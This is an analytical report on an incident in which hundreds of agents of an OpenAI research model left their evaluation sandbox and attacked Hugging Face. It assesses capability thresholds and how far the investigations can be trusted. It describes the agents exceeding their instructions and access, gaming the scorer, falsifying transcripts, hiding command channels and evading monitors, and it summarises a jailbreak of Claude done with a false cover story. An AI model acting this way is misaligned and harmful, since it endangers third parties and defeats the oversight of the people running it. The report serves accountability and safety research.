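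The strongest argument for High is that OpenAI's own description of that level already covers automated operations against "reasonably hardened targets". When OpenAI was still preparing for its first High-rated models, TechInformed reported that the company's account of High included working zero-day exploits against well-defended systems, or real help with stealthy intrusions into company networks. That fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face. Evidence that the agents used new flaws against a well-defended company therefore shows only that the model is High. To place it at Critical, the experts would also have to show that the strategy was novel.

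#### Was the strategy novel?

The new flaws are enough to make the strategy novel by the standard of OpenAI's own examples. The agents' methods of command and control are arguably novel too. The agents sent orders to the hijacked servers through a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site, which the servers checked every five seconds. At another stage, the agents had an outside website take a screenshot of a page containing stolen data, then read the data from the picture. OpenAI describes this as a "creative use" of public tools.

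Most parts of the attack were nevertheless old. Human attackers also look for leaked passwords, steal keys, move from one machine to the next and hide their orders in ordinary web traffic. OpenAI admits that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions", and expects future attacks to be more sophisticated than this one. OpenAI also calls the incident the first known case of an automated collective attacking without authorisation, but a new kind of attacker does not by itself meet the attack condition, which requires a new strategy.

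The strategy is better seen as novel in the sense that OpenAI's framework suggests, because a new combination of old methods can still surprise a defender, and the agents also had new flaws to exploit. Someone who takes "novel" to require a technique that no human attacker had tried before would disagree.

#### Did the agents have only a high-level goal?

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning, which OpenAI published, that the user had asked it to exploit the assigned target, "not external HF". The agents chose which company to attack, how to get in and the order of the steps.

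However, OpenAI did ask the models to hack. It says the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". Each task required an agent to exploit a particular piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. An opponent could say that this is much more specific than a high-level goal, and that a model pushed towards exploitation will naturally look for more things to exploit.

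This objection may help explain why the agents attacked anyone, but it is weaker as an argument about their skill, because details about an assigned program would not have helped them plan a route through Hugging Face's clusters. Unless the unpublished instructions contain something surprising, the agents had less guidance for that attack than the condition allows.

The attack condition requires the model to carry out an attack, and the agents did, even though the attack failed in its purpose. OpenAI reports that it did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the hidden answer and continued only because they wrongly believed that the marking software would also check how they had found it. The technical report nevertheless says that the collective "successfully completed its objectives". Both statements can be true if the objectives were to gain access and obtain private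 data.

The internal research model's actions fit the attack condition if we read "novel" in line with OpenAI's own examples and count Hugging Face as hardened. The text gives good support for that reading of "novel", but an honest assessor could decide either way on whether Hugging Face was hardened.

### No determination for the internal research model

OpenAI's technical report contains no determination for any of the models. The Preparedness Framework appears only in a closing passage about internal oversight, where OpenAI writes that its investigation and repairs had been "subject to review" through its safety governance processes but does not give the result of that review. The word "critical" occurs several times, but in its everyday sense, as in "a critical shift in the security landscape".

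On 7 August, after the incident, OpenAI wrote that "previous models, including GPT-5.6-Sol" had been assessed as High. This makes its position on GPT-5.6 Sol clear. The phrase "previous models" might also include the internal research model, but OpenAI did not name it, and the phrase more likely means the models it had released.

On 1 September OpenAI called Astra "the first model we are designating at this level". If that is accurate, OpenAI had not given the internal research model a Critical rating before then, even privately. It may have assessed that model and found it below the threshold, or it may never have formally assessed it. In November OpenAI was still drawing lessons from the incident, mainly that sandboxes alone cannot contain highly capable models. It does not appear to have ruled on the internal research model since.

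The outside investigation had a different purpose. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three researchers tried to understand how the agents had behaved. OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the kernel exploit and the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster, both of which an assessor of cyber capability would want to examine.

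OpenAI may have seen little practical need for a rating. On 25 July, the day Fortune published the experts' statements, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the internal research model and models derived from it. For that one model, this already met the initial requirements of a Critical rating. A rating would still have been useful to people outside OpenAI, because it would have shown how strictly the company interprets its threshold.

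### How much of the dispute is about words

OpenAI and the experts do not appear to disagree about what happened that weekend. Some missing facts could change entries in the table. The agents' full instructions would show how much guidance they had. An explanation of how they took over the virtual machine on 9 July, together with severity scores for the new flaws, would help in judging whether the incident meets "all severity levels". A description of Hugging Face's defences before the attack would make the argument about whether its systems were "hardened" less speculative.

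Even so, careful people could disagree about whether Hugging Face was "hardened" or only "reasonably hardened", and about whether the strategy was novel. The dispute over the attack condition, where the experts have their better argument, is therefore mostly about what the words mean. OpenAI could resolve much of it by publishing its interpretation and explaining why this attack did or did not qualify.

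Judging the exploit condition requires more facts, mostly from outside the incident. Even if OpenAI defined "many", further details about Artifactory and Hugging Face would not show what the model could do to a range of other well-defended systems. Somebody would have to test the model on those systems.

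## How do we know what happened, and how far can the reports be trusted?

Nearly everything known about the intrusion comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, or from outsiders using data that one of them supplied. Their records are very good evidence that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and fairly good evidence of how they did it. The records are much weaker evidence of the model's skill, because neither company kept them to measure it.

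### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face described the attack publicly on 16 July but could not name the attacker. Its monitoring software, which uses an AI model to sort security alerts, had detected the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to work out the order of events, which credentials the intruder had touched and which actions were decoys, from a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions. It tried commercial models first, but their safety filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

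Hugging Face later published a fuller timeline. According to its summary, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reprinted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the agents took about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. They had taken over another company's online sandbox and were using it as a base. While fighting off the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the logs the agents had left there and compared them with records from its own servers. Because the company could see both the commands and their effects, the timeline is solid evidence of what the agents did to Hugging Face. However, the company recovered only part of the logs and deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted commands.

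Hugging Face could not see into OpenAI's network, view the agents' message board or read their reasoning. Its summary refers to "the agent", but METR later counted about 700. Hugging Face relied on OpenAI's public statement for the escape from the sandbox, and OpenAI said on 28 July that it was contributing to Hugging Face's post-mortem, so the timeline is not fully independent of OpenAI. Hugging Face wrote its 16 July post before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI, which makes that post independent.

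Hugging Face believed the agents were trying to steal test solutions. The only customer content the agents had opened was five datasets, whose names and files suggested a connection with ExploitGym or CyberGym, another hacking benchmark.

### How the two companies' records matched

On 19 July an alert notified OpenAI of unusual activity in its research systems. Its security team investigated and found an account on an outside storage service where agents had been keeping tools, credentials and data. The next day, according to OpenAI's technical report, the team found Hugging Face credentials among the files from that account and contacted Hugging Face.

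Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its own investigation had shown that the attacker had them. It had also found the same storage account and the host name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

The agents had found some Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset, where another intruder could have found them too, and OpenAI treated this first match as showing only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The host name is much stronger evidence because it belonged to a server that OpenAI ran for its own research. An unrelated attacker would have had little reason to involve that server, and even less to use the same storage account. Each company also had its part of the evidence before they compared findings, so it is unlikely that either fitted its records to the other's.

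The transcripts record the agents planning and carrying out the attack on Hugging Face. For practical purposes, this rules out the possibility that a human broke into OpenAI's systems and attacked from there, which might have left the same traces.

The match is still very weak evidence of capability. Investigators would have found the same credentials, host name and account if Hugging Face had been easy to break into, or if an OpenAI employee had guided the agents at every step. These details also point to a company rather than a model. To find out which model had done the work, investigators needed the transcripts, which only OpenAI had.

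### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI made its first statement on 21 July, a day after the match. It knew which models it had been running and what test it had given them. It called its findings preliminary but also wrote that "all evidence suggests" the models were fixed on solving the test. That was a strong claim to make so early in an investigation, and METR's later work complicated it.

The statement also made OpenAI's detection look better than it was. Immediately after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered "this anomalous activity internally". But the technical report shows that the 19 July alert concerned the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face break-in to its own agents a week after the break-in had ended and four days after Hugging Face had announced it.

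The technical report of 26 August is far more detailed and describes several of OpenAI's own mistakes. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, helped to "validate key findings". That is a useful check, but CrowdStrike was working for OpenAI. OpenAI describes it as one of the experts hired to assist its outside lawyers.

OpenAI describes the successful attacks step by step, while its introduction covers the failed ones in a single sentence, as "a variety of other unsuccessful exploitation activities". That is natural in an account of a break-in, because the victims need to know what worked. But readers can't work out how often the model succeeded without knowing how often it failed, so the account is less useful for judging the model's capability.

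### The METR and Redwood investigation

Three outside researchers saw much of the raw material: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. OpenAI invited them on site for six days in total, two at the end of July and four over two visits in August. They could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, for the analysis.

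The researchers' two main sources were a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had compiled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third visit, it added a broader set meant to cover every agent that had used the main board during the attack.

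To check how complete OpenAI's selection was, the researchers took 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. The test was sensible because it meant they did not simply have to trust the selection.

The extra visits made a large difference. Cotra said that the team's view had "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood how the agents were organised only on the last day (The Indian Express, *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, republished from The New York Times). For example, they first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was an agent's name, usually given to an agent that assigned work to many of the others.

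OpenAI set the dates for the investigation, 26 June to 13 July, though nearly everything the team read came from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI added the last question.

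None of the seven covers how capable the model was. The researchers also could not run the internal research model, because OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and said that its own staff could not use it either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it prevented the researchers from testing the same model on a different well-defended target under controlled conditions, the experiment that would have helped most with the threshold question.

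#### AI agents did most of the reading

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, tokens being the word fragments that models read and write. Three people could not read all of that in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

The results were not very reliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk said the main problem was that the AI analysis was "very credulous", tending to accept the reasoning of the agents it was reading about. Greenblatt half-seriously called the exercise a "slop-vestigation", according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). METR noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but was not confident it would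 have caught one.

METR warned that the AI analysis might "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination" of what the agents had done. This bears directly on whether the model was Critical, because anyone who cites the more striking stories in METR's report as evidence of skill is relying partly on one OpenAI model's assessment of another.

The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, although every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test.

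These problems cast more doubt on claims about what the agents were trying to do and how well they worked together than on the outline of the attack, which Hugging Face's server records support separately. Agreement between METR and OpenAI about the agents' aims and coordination is also weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI's report drew partly on METR's work, and METR had not seen that report before publication or been asked to check it.

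### Who controlled the terms

METR and Redwood were free to describe the general terms of the arrangement, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from their report. OpenAI limited them to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, so they paraphrased some of the rest. It also commented on the draft, and the researchers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They kept the right to tell readers whether OpenAI had made any important removals that they could not acknowledge in the text, and they say on the first page that it had made none.

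Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that the investigation had covered only a small part of what happened, "and arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure probably mattered more for judging the incident's severity. He was not a hostile outsider, since one of his own staff had worked on the investigation. OpenAI's reason for stopping at 13 July was that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day. This makes sense for a study of that attack, but it also kept METR and Redwood from examining the part most embarrassing to OpenAI's security team. OpenAI said that its own advisers, including CrowdStrike, were checking its understanding of what the models had done inside its network. The omission matters less for the threshold question, because OpenAI attributes the takeover to a different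 model.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, praised the researchers but objected that METR and Redwood would be able to take part in future investigations only if OpenAI wanted them there, while OpenAI got credit for allowing an independent one. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes.

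METR defends itself in a footnote but concedes part of this. It says that its work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the researchers knew they might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. It admits that these concerns affected some drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but stands by the report's substantive claims. It also credits OpenAI with sharing over a thousand unredacted transcripts and answering questions at a very busy time.

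The researchers had a fair reason to accept the terms. If they had insisted on complete freedom, they might have seen no transcripts at all, and what they published was unflattering to OpenAI. Such terms are more likely to soften the tone of a report, or keep researchers from asking a question, than to produce a false statement, but the questions they didn't ask include the one about capability.

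#### What METR wanted instead

METR had set out a more ambitious plan the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. As The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes it, companies would track incidents in which agents misbehave and investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely. They would be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR accepted that this could take weeks or months.

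At OpenAI, METR had the transcripts and interviewed nine researchers, but it had no working copy of the main model and did not study how training had produced the behaviour. METR's plan for investigations is mostly about propensity, meaning why a model misbehaved and whether it might do worse. Even a full investigation on that plan might not settle whether the model had crossed the threshold, though a team that could run the model could also test its abilities.

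Other arrangements have given outsiders more access in some respects, but with different restrictions. In October, The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported on a separate exercise that ran from 21 July to 11 August and overlapped with the Hugging Face investigation. One researcher each from METR and Redwood could see OpenAI's internal code and documents and speak to some of its technical staff. Among other things, they found a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. In this case, the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

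OpenAI keeps a good deal of control under the agreements it announced in November with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security or commercial reasons and chooses which employees Apollo may talk to. Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI, but the magazine bases these details on the published terms.

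### How the account changed in five weeks

| Question | OpenAI's statement of 21 July | The reports of 26 August |
|---|---|---|
| Which model led? | A "combination" of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model | Mainly the internal research model. METR estimates that it powered about 95% of the agents, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5% |
| How many agents took part? | No figure | About 1,200 used the message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR |
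| What did they want? | Test solutions from Hugging Face's database | OpenAI: to solve the test tasks, with material they thought Hugging Face might hold. METR: mainly to learn how the scorer worked |
| When did the trouble start? | During this evaluation | Agents had been leaving each other notes since May |

OpenAI and METR agree that the agents were trying to do well on the test, but still differ somewhat about what the agents were looking for. OpenAI stresses that they went to Hugging Face for useful material, including solutions. METR thinks they mostly hoped to learn from records of other test runs how the scorer, the software that marked their answers, made its decisions.

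METR has the better argument. Many of the agents were sure that their tasks were impossible, and they could already produce the hidden answers, so stealing solutions would not have helped them much. They lacked a way to make an answer look honestly earned. Hugging Face's evidence about the five datasets fits either explanation, because files connected with the test could have held answers or clues about the marking. But METR's reading depends on transcripts that AI agents had largely sorted and summarised, and METR says only that making answers look honestly earned "seemed" to be the main motive.

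The experts who spoke to Fortune on 25 July had little more information than the first column contains, but most of the facts they relied on have held up. For example, the later reports confirm what Tyler Johnston said about how the attack was carried out. The parts of the first account that changed were those that depended on reading the transcripts, such as how the agents were organised and what they were trying to achieve.

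Some of the changes affect the threshold question. OpenAI rates one model at a time, but on 25 July the public did not know that a single model had done nearly all the work. A reader of the first statement could easily have blamed GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model it named. The experts also did not know that hundreds of agents had shared their discoveries, which makes it harder to say what one agent could have done alone. But the later reports also revealed more previously unknown flaws, which strengthens the experts' case. First reports do not always exaggerate, so readers in July had no simple way to correct them.

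In the first week, an expert could reasonably say, as Peter Wildeford roughly did, that the incident might meet the definition and that OpenAI should explain why it did not. A confident verdict either way would have depended on facts that hardly anyone outside OpenAI had yet seen.

### OpenAI's reasons to shade its account

OpenAI had reasons both to play down a serious breach and to advertise a powerful model. Its first statement shows signs of both. In it, OpenAI called the test environment "highly isolated" and the models' abilities "state-of-the-art", and encouraged other companies to apply for access to its cybersecurity models.

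It is much more plausible that the attack was real, and that OpenAI described it in words that suited the company, than that it was the marketing stunt some people took it for. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* calls the stunt theory ridiculous, because OpenAI had lost control of its models, failed to notice for several days and ended up with law enforcement involved. Hugging Face also went public first, so it would have had to help with a stunt or be unusually willing to be the victim.

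The two motives usually favour opposite accounts, but both favour describing the sandbox as highly isolated. If it was, OpenAI had been careful and the models were very skilled. If Heidy Khlaaf is right that it was never properly sealed, OpenAI looks worse and the models look less impressive. Hugging Face has a similar interest, since any hacked company would rather have been hacked by an extraordinary attacker than by an ordinary one. Words such as "hardened" and "unprecedented" therefore deserve little weight without supporting details, even if the two companies agree.

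OpenAI's silence about the internal research model is not good evidence that it was hiding a Critical result. OpenAI would have some reason to praise the model's skill and avoid the word "Critical", because strong capabilities help to sell a model while the formal rating brings obligations during development. It more or less did this in July and August. But a company still reviewing the model might have written the same things, and OpenAI did apply the rating to Astra in September, just before releasing it.

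OpenAI is most believable when it admits something against its own interest. Its technical report says that on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way into other parts of the network. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. This admission makes OpenAI look careless and does not help sell a model, so there is little reason to doubt it.

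Outsiders can assess only what companies choose to disclose. Platformer points out that nobody required OpenAI to publish so much detail. OpenAI itself said in September that the AI industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour, according to CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*. Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, told The New York Times that he believed the incident was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily.

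His caution was justified. Soon after the August reports, CBS News said outside researchers had found another message board, this one on an obscure German wiki, that OpenAI's agents had started in May. It held roughly 18,000 messages, and in some of them agents discussed how to cheat on their tests.

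## What besides the model's own ability could explain the result?

A *confounder* is something other than the model's own ability that could have produced the break-in. Two confounders leave real doubt about what the internal research model can do. Hundreds of agents shared their discoveries, and Hugging Face may have been an easier target than those the Critical threshold describes. The evidence nearly rules out a third confounder, that humans directed the break-in. The tools, the large computing budget and the missing safeguards matter less than they seem to, because OpenAI's threshold already allows for them.

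The blogger Philipp Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, finds "model-only explanations weak" because tools, security and orchestration surround the model. That is a good reason not to attribute the whole incident to the model's skill. But those surroundings can also hold a model back, so accounting for them will sometimes raise the estimate of its ability.

### Human direction

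If a person picks the target, approves each stage or corrects mistakes, observers may credit the model with that person's skill and overestimate its ability. A case from ten months before the Hugging Face incident suggests that this can happen even when a person does only a small share of the work.

The case comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, detected a spying operation and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it labelled GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

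The attackers built their own framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It split each attack into small technical jobs, such as scanning a network or testing a credential, and gave them to separate copies of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The attackers also told Claude that they worked for real security firms and that it was helping with defensive tests.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that humans supplied 10 to 20 per cent of the total effort. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw and writing an exploit, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In another, Claude took two to six hours to extract and sort the contents of a database, and the operator's part took 5 to 20 minutes.

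Those few minutes included most of the important decisions. Humans chose the targets, decided when to move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen credentials and chose what to take. They also had to check Claude's results, because it often overstated what it had found and occasionally made things up. For instance, it claimed to have credentials that turned out not to work and presented public information as a critical discovery. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Without the operator, Claude might have spent hours trying to use access it did not have, so the human share of the effort is a poor measure of how much the attack depended on humans.

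The attackers relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. In Homeland Security Newswire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025), Jason Van der Schyff, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, attributed the campaign to operators who knew how to get past the model's guardrails, rather than to "an unusually powerful model". That explains how they got Claude to comply, but Claude still needed some skill to do the work.

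Outsiders had little evidence against which to check Anthropic's account. Homeland Security Newswire noted that the company did not reveal how it had detected the intrusion or attributed it to China. Anthropic's report names no victims and omits the usual technical indicators, such as network addresses or samples of attack code, that would help other defenders look for the same group. Anthropic inferred how the work was divided between Claude and the attackers from the speed, volume and pattern of requests, and it could see only what the attackers did with Claude. If they did other work elsewhere, the human share was larger than Anthropic estimated.

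The evidence about human direction is much better for the Hugging Face incident. No operator chose the company as a target or approved any stage of the attack. According to METR, each agent was told to use only one specified flaw against its assigned program, and that it would fail if it used another method. Attacking Hugging Face therefore went against the agents' instructions, so the unpublished wording of those instructions is unlikely to have contained a useful hint.

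A person is very unlikely to have secretly organised the agents by posing as one and posting orders on the message board. METR sampled 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them and another six to an agent.

The agents did help one another. They checked each other's work by reproducing the methods that others had found, which may have replaced some of the checking that GTG-1002's operators did. This did not catch every mistake, and some agents made confident but wrong predictions about when their containers would reset. The attack shows that the collective could work without a human, but a lone agent might have needed one to correct its mistakes.

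Testers can remove this confounder by recording every human input and letting nobody intervene after the start. For GTG-1002, that would mean running the same framework with every approval granted automatically. The Hugging Face attack came close to such a test by accident.

### Tools and computing budget

OpenAI's research containers could give an agent a command line, Python, a browser and a way to install software. Some agents had reasoning budgets far beyond those in OpenAI's products. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to run for many days. The longer an agent could work, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and find the message board.

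The result is therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could do with the model. It is more relevant to the Critical threshold, because that threshold covers a "tool-augmented" model and OpenAI tests for it at the highest settings. A well-funded attacker could also pay for long runs and build a harness, as GTG-1002 did.

Tools would weaken the evidence of the model's own ability if they contained the solution. A harness that included a working exploit for Hugging Face, for example, would explain most of the break-in. OpenAI does not describe anything like that, and it classifies the two main flaws at Hugging Face as zero-days, so the agents had no published exploit to copy.

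The agents needed internet access to attack Hugging Face, and they had to spend time and effort getting it. A real attacker would start with an internet connection, so in this respect the incident probably understates what the model could do.

The set-up also hindered the agents in other ways. They had to communicate by putting messages in folder names, and their containers sometimes reset and wiped their recent memory. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR's AI analysis had ranked as the main coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process stopped them. This happened only about 21 hours after an agent first read files from a Hugging Face server, and the attack might have gone further if they had kept running.

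OpenAI could measure the effect of tools and budget by running the model at several budgets, including one its customers can buy, and then in a harness designed for security work. If the model succeeded only with a very large budget, it could still meet the threshold, but fewer people could use it that way.

### The safeguards that OpenAI switched off

OpenAI emphasises in its technical report that the agents ran without the protections it gives customers. After the incident, it built a test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its assigned task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, a production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a product gives its model) could reduce these attacks more than 100-fold, compared with the lighter prompts OpenAI uses for research models. It is unclear which set-up produced this figure, because OpenAI refers to the ChatGPT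 harness in one passage and to the harness of Codex, its coding agent, in another.

This finding concerns the model's propensity to attack. A prompt that tells a model to stay within bounds can make it much less likely to try an attack without making its attacks less likely to succeed, and an attacker who controls the harness can leave that prompt out. The figure therefore doesn't help show that the model was below Critical.

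It does matter for the risk from ordinary use. OpenAI also found that its auto-review system, in which a second model checks risky actions before they run, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tested. If these results hold up, a customer's agent is much less likely to start a similar attack by accident. Deliberate misuse is harder to prevent, since GTG-1002 got past Claude's safeguards by giving it a false story and a series of small tasks.

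The impossible tasks in ExploitGym also made agents more inclined to cheat. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with solvable tasks had less reason to look for a way to cheat. Although the impossible tasks did not make Hugging Face any easier to break into, they help explain why so many agents looked for a way to cheat, and they make the incident a misleading basis for estimating how often models attack other companies.

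The safeguards that remained may have made the model look less capable than it was. METR understood that the internal research model was not a "helpful-only" version, meaning one trained to comply with almost any request. A few agents held back. One found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering. A different agent avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but continued the attack. OpenAI's framework calls for tests on a version that hardly ever refuses, and such a version might have gone further.

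### Practice during training

The internal research model had some practice with the systems it attacked. According to OpenAI, part of its training took place while agents had an unintended message board and internet access through Artifactory. Training also rewarded similar tricks. In one task, an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original exploited a flaw in the set-up, copied the hidden original and received a positive reward. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model.

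An ability gained through practice is real, but it may be narrower than it looks. Someone who has spent weeks picking one make of lock will open it faster than a newcomer, but may be no better with other makes. The escapes through Artifactory are therefore weaker evidence of what the model could do against unfamiliar software than they first appear.

This objection applies less to the break-in at Hugging Face, although agents had used the site before. In May, agents in other training runs found exposed Hugging Face credentials, and one set up a small web application there to relay its internet traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that this application was connected with the July intrusion. It also does not report any earlier practice on the dataset-processing software in which the agents found the two new flaws. A test on systems that the model had never encountered in training would show how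 much the practice mattered.

### Hundreds of agents

The attacker was a group of agents, though early coverage often described it as a single agent. Breached.Company, a small trade site, later corrected its own reporting of this. About 1,200 agents were on the message board, and about 700 were in the attack. Together they could make many more attempts than a lone agent, and each could start from what the others had already found.

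METR's timeline shows how the sharing worked. Agent 38148c posted the leaked Hugging Face credentials and early the next day discovered how to read files from the company's servers. Agent CURRENT reproduced the method, and another set up a place on the board to organise the work. Hundreds of agents then dropped other projects to join. About eleven hours after agents obtained the first files, agent JAN183411 ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server.

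On this account, different agents made the two main breakthroughs. But OpenAI credits "an instance" of the internal research model with the main chain of attacks, from reading server files to setting up private command channels. OpenAI may be using "an instance" loosely, or one agent may have repeated the earlier steps and then continued alone. In the second case, if the agent needed only one or two tips from the board, it came close to carrying out the attacks by itself.

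#### Is a collective's feat the model's?

There is a good case for attributing the result to the model's own ability. Nearly all the attackers were copies of one model, so the group had no stronger member to do the hard parts. The agents also organised themselves. JAN183411 and an agent called LILY assigned others to particular parts of the attack, and nobody at OpenAI had designed that arrangement. Anyone who can run one copy of a model can run hundreds with enough money, and a threshold for catastrophic risk ought to account for that.

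A group of agents may be able to do things that none of them can do alone. A result would then depend on how many agents there were and how they communicated, and OpenAI could never test every arrangement. This makes it hard to show that a model is *not* Critical, but it is a weaker objection to a success that has already happened, especially since the agents devised the arrangement themselves. The attack should count as the model's if the claim is about the model running as a large group, but it does not show that one copy could do the same.

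METR concluded that the agents reached some milestones that even a very long-lived agent probably could not have reached alone, but it was writing mainly about their projects to fool the scorer. For example, an agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it cannot see what the scorer does next. Some agents helped the others, at some risk to their own tasks, by leaving scripts that would report to the board after they themselves had stopped running.

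The attack on Hugging Face had no step that obviously required a second agent. One agent could in principle have found the credentials, read the files, run commands and moved through the network. METR also found it hard to tell how much coordination had helped the agents in the scorer projects and how much it had distracted them. Some of it worked badly. For example, one agent announced a risky plan and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. The published facts fit equally well with a group that mainly saved time, so they don't show that the group was essential.

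OpenAI could separate the advantage of making many attempts from the advantage of sharing by testing three setups with the same total computation: one long-running agent, hundreds of agents that cannot communicate, and hundreds that can. If the isolated agents did as well as the connected ones, the number of attempts would explain the success better than sharing would.

### What each model contributed

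GPT-5.6 Sol might seem an obvious comparison, since OpenAI rated it High and ran it in the same tests. It achieved much less. Besides the agent that reproduced an exploit, OpenAI describes two others. One checked some leaked Hugging Face credentials and created a new repository, and the other took a server credential from the message board and read ten protected rows of a dataset.

Reproducing an exploit is weak evidence either way about whether Sol could have found it on its own, because an agent that already has a working method has little reason to look for another.

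Sol's share of the attackers, about 5 per cent, is also hard to interpret. OpenAI may have launched many more agents with the internal model, and METR's published account does not give the number of agents for each model. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot work out which model was more likely to join the attack, let alone which was more likely to succeed.

The internal research model may have differed from Sol more in persistence than in knowledge of hacking. OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale and says it trained the internal model for persistence and for working with other agents. Persistence is partly a capability, because a model has to keep track of a long task, and partly a propensity, because a model that is able to continue may still give up. An attacker can respond to a model giving up by restarting it or telling it to continue. If Sol did as well as the internal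 model with that help, OpenAI would have reason to doubt either Sol's High rating or the claim that the incident was evidence of Critical.

A fair comparison would give both models the same budget, instructions and number of agents, and would give neither access to the other's findings.

### Luck and weak defences

Mistakes by people and companies made the attack easier. The Hugging Face credentials had leaked, and OpenAI gave its agents shared credentials for Artifactory, which let them use the message board without exploiting any flaw.

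Both companies also missed chances to stop the agents. Around 26 May, a team inside OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. This was a month before the June alert that failed to stop the test run. After the intrusion, Hugging Face changed its alerts so that a serious signal would reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its response had been slower over the weekend of the attack. An intruder needs less skill to go unnoticed when nobody is looking than when defenders are alert.

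All this makes the model look more capable than it would against a better-run target. Specialists who read Hugging Face's timeline disagreed about how hard the attack had been. Elastic, which sells security monitoring software, called the path "familiar" and wrote that it already has rules for detecting that kind of behaviour. But Elastic has a commercial interest in saying so, and detection might not have stopped the attack in time. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, called the attack "very sophisticated". He also noted that JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, had listed eight separate flaws in its release notes and apparently credited OpenAI with finding them.

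Both descriptions can be accurate, because the agents used new flaws to get in and then moved through the network in ways that defenders know well. The eight flaws are good evidence that careless configuration doesn't explain everything, though they shouldn't all count as the agents' work. OpenAI's technical report describes at least four that the agents exploited, and OpenAI staff may have found others while examining the software afterwards.

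Luck is a less convincing explanation because the agents succeeded more than once. At Hugging Face alone, they found separate ways to read files, leak part of a server's memory and run commands.

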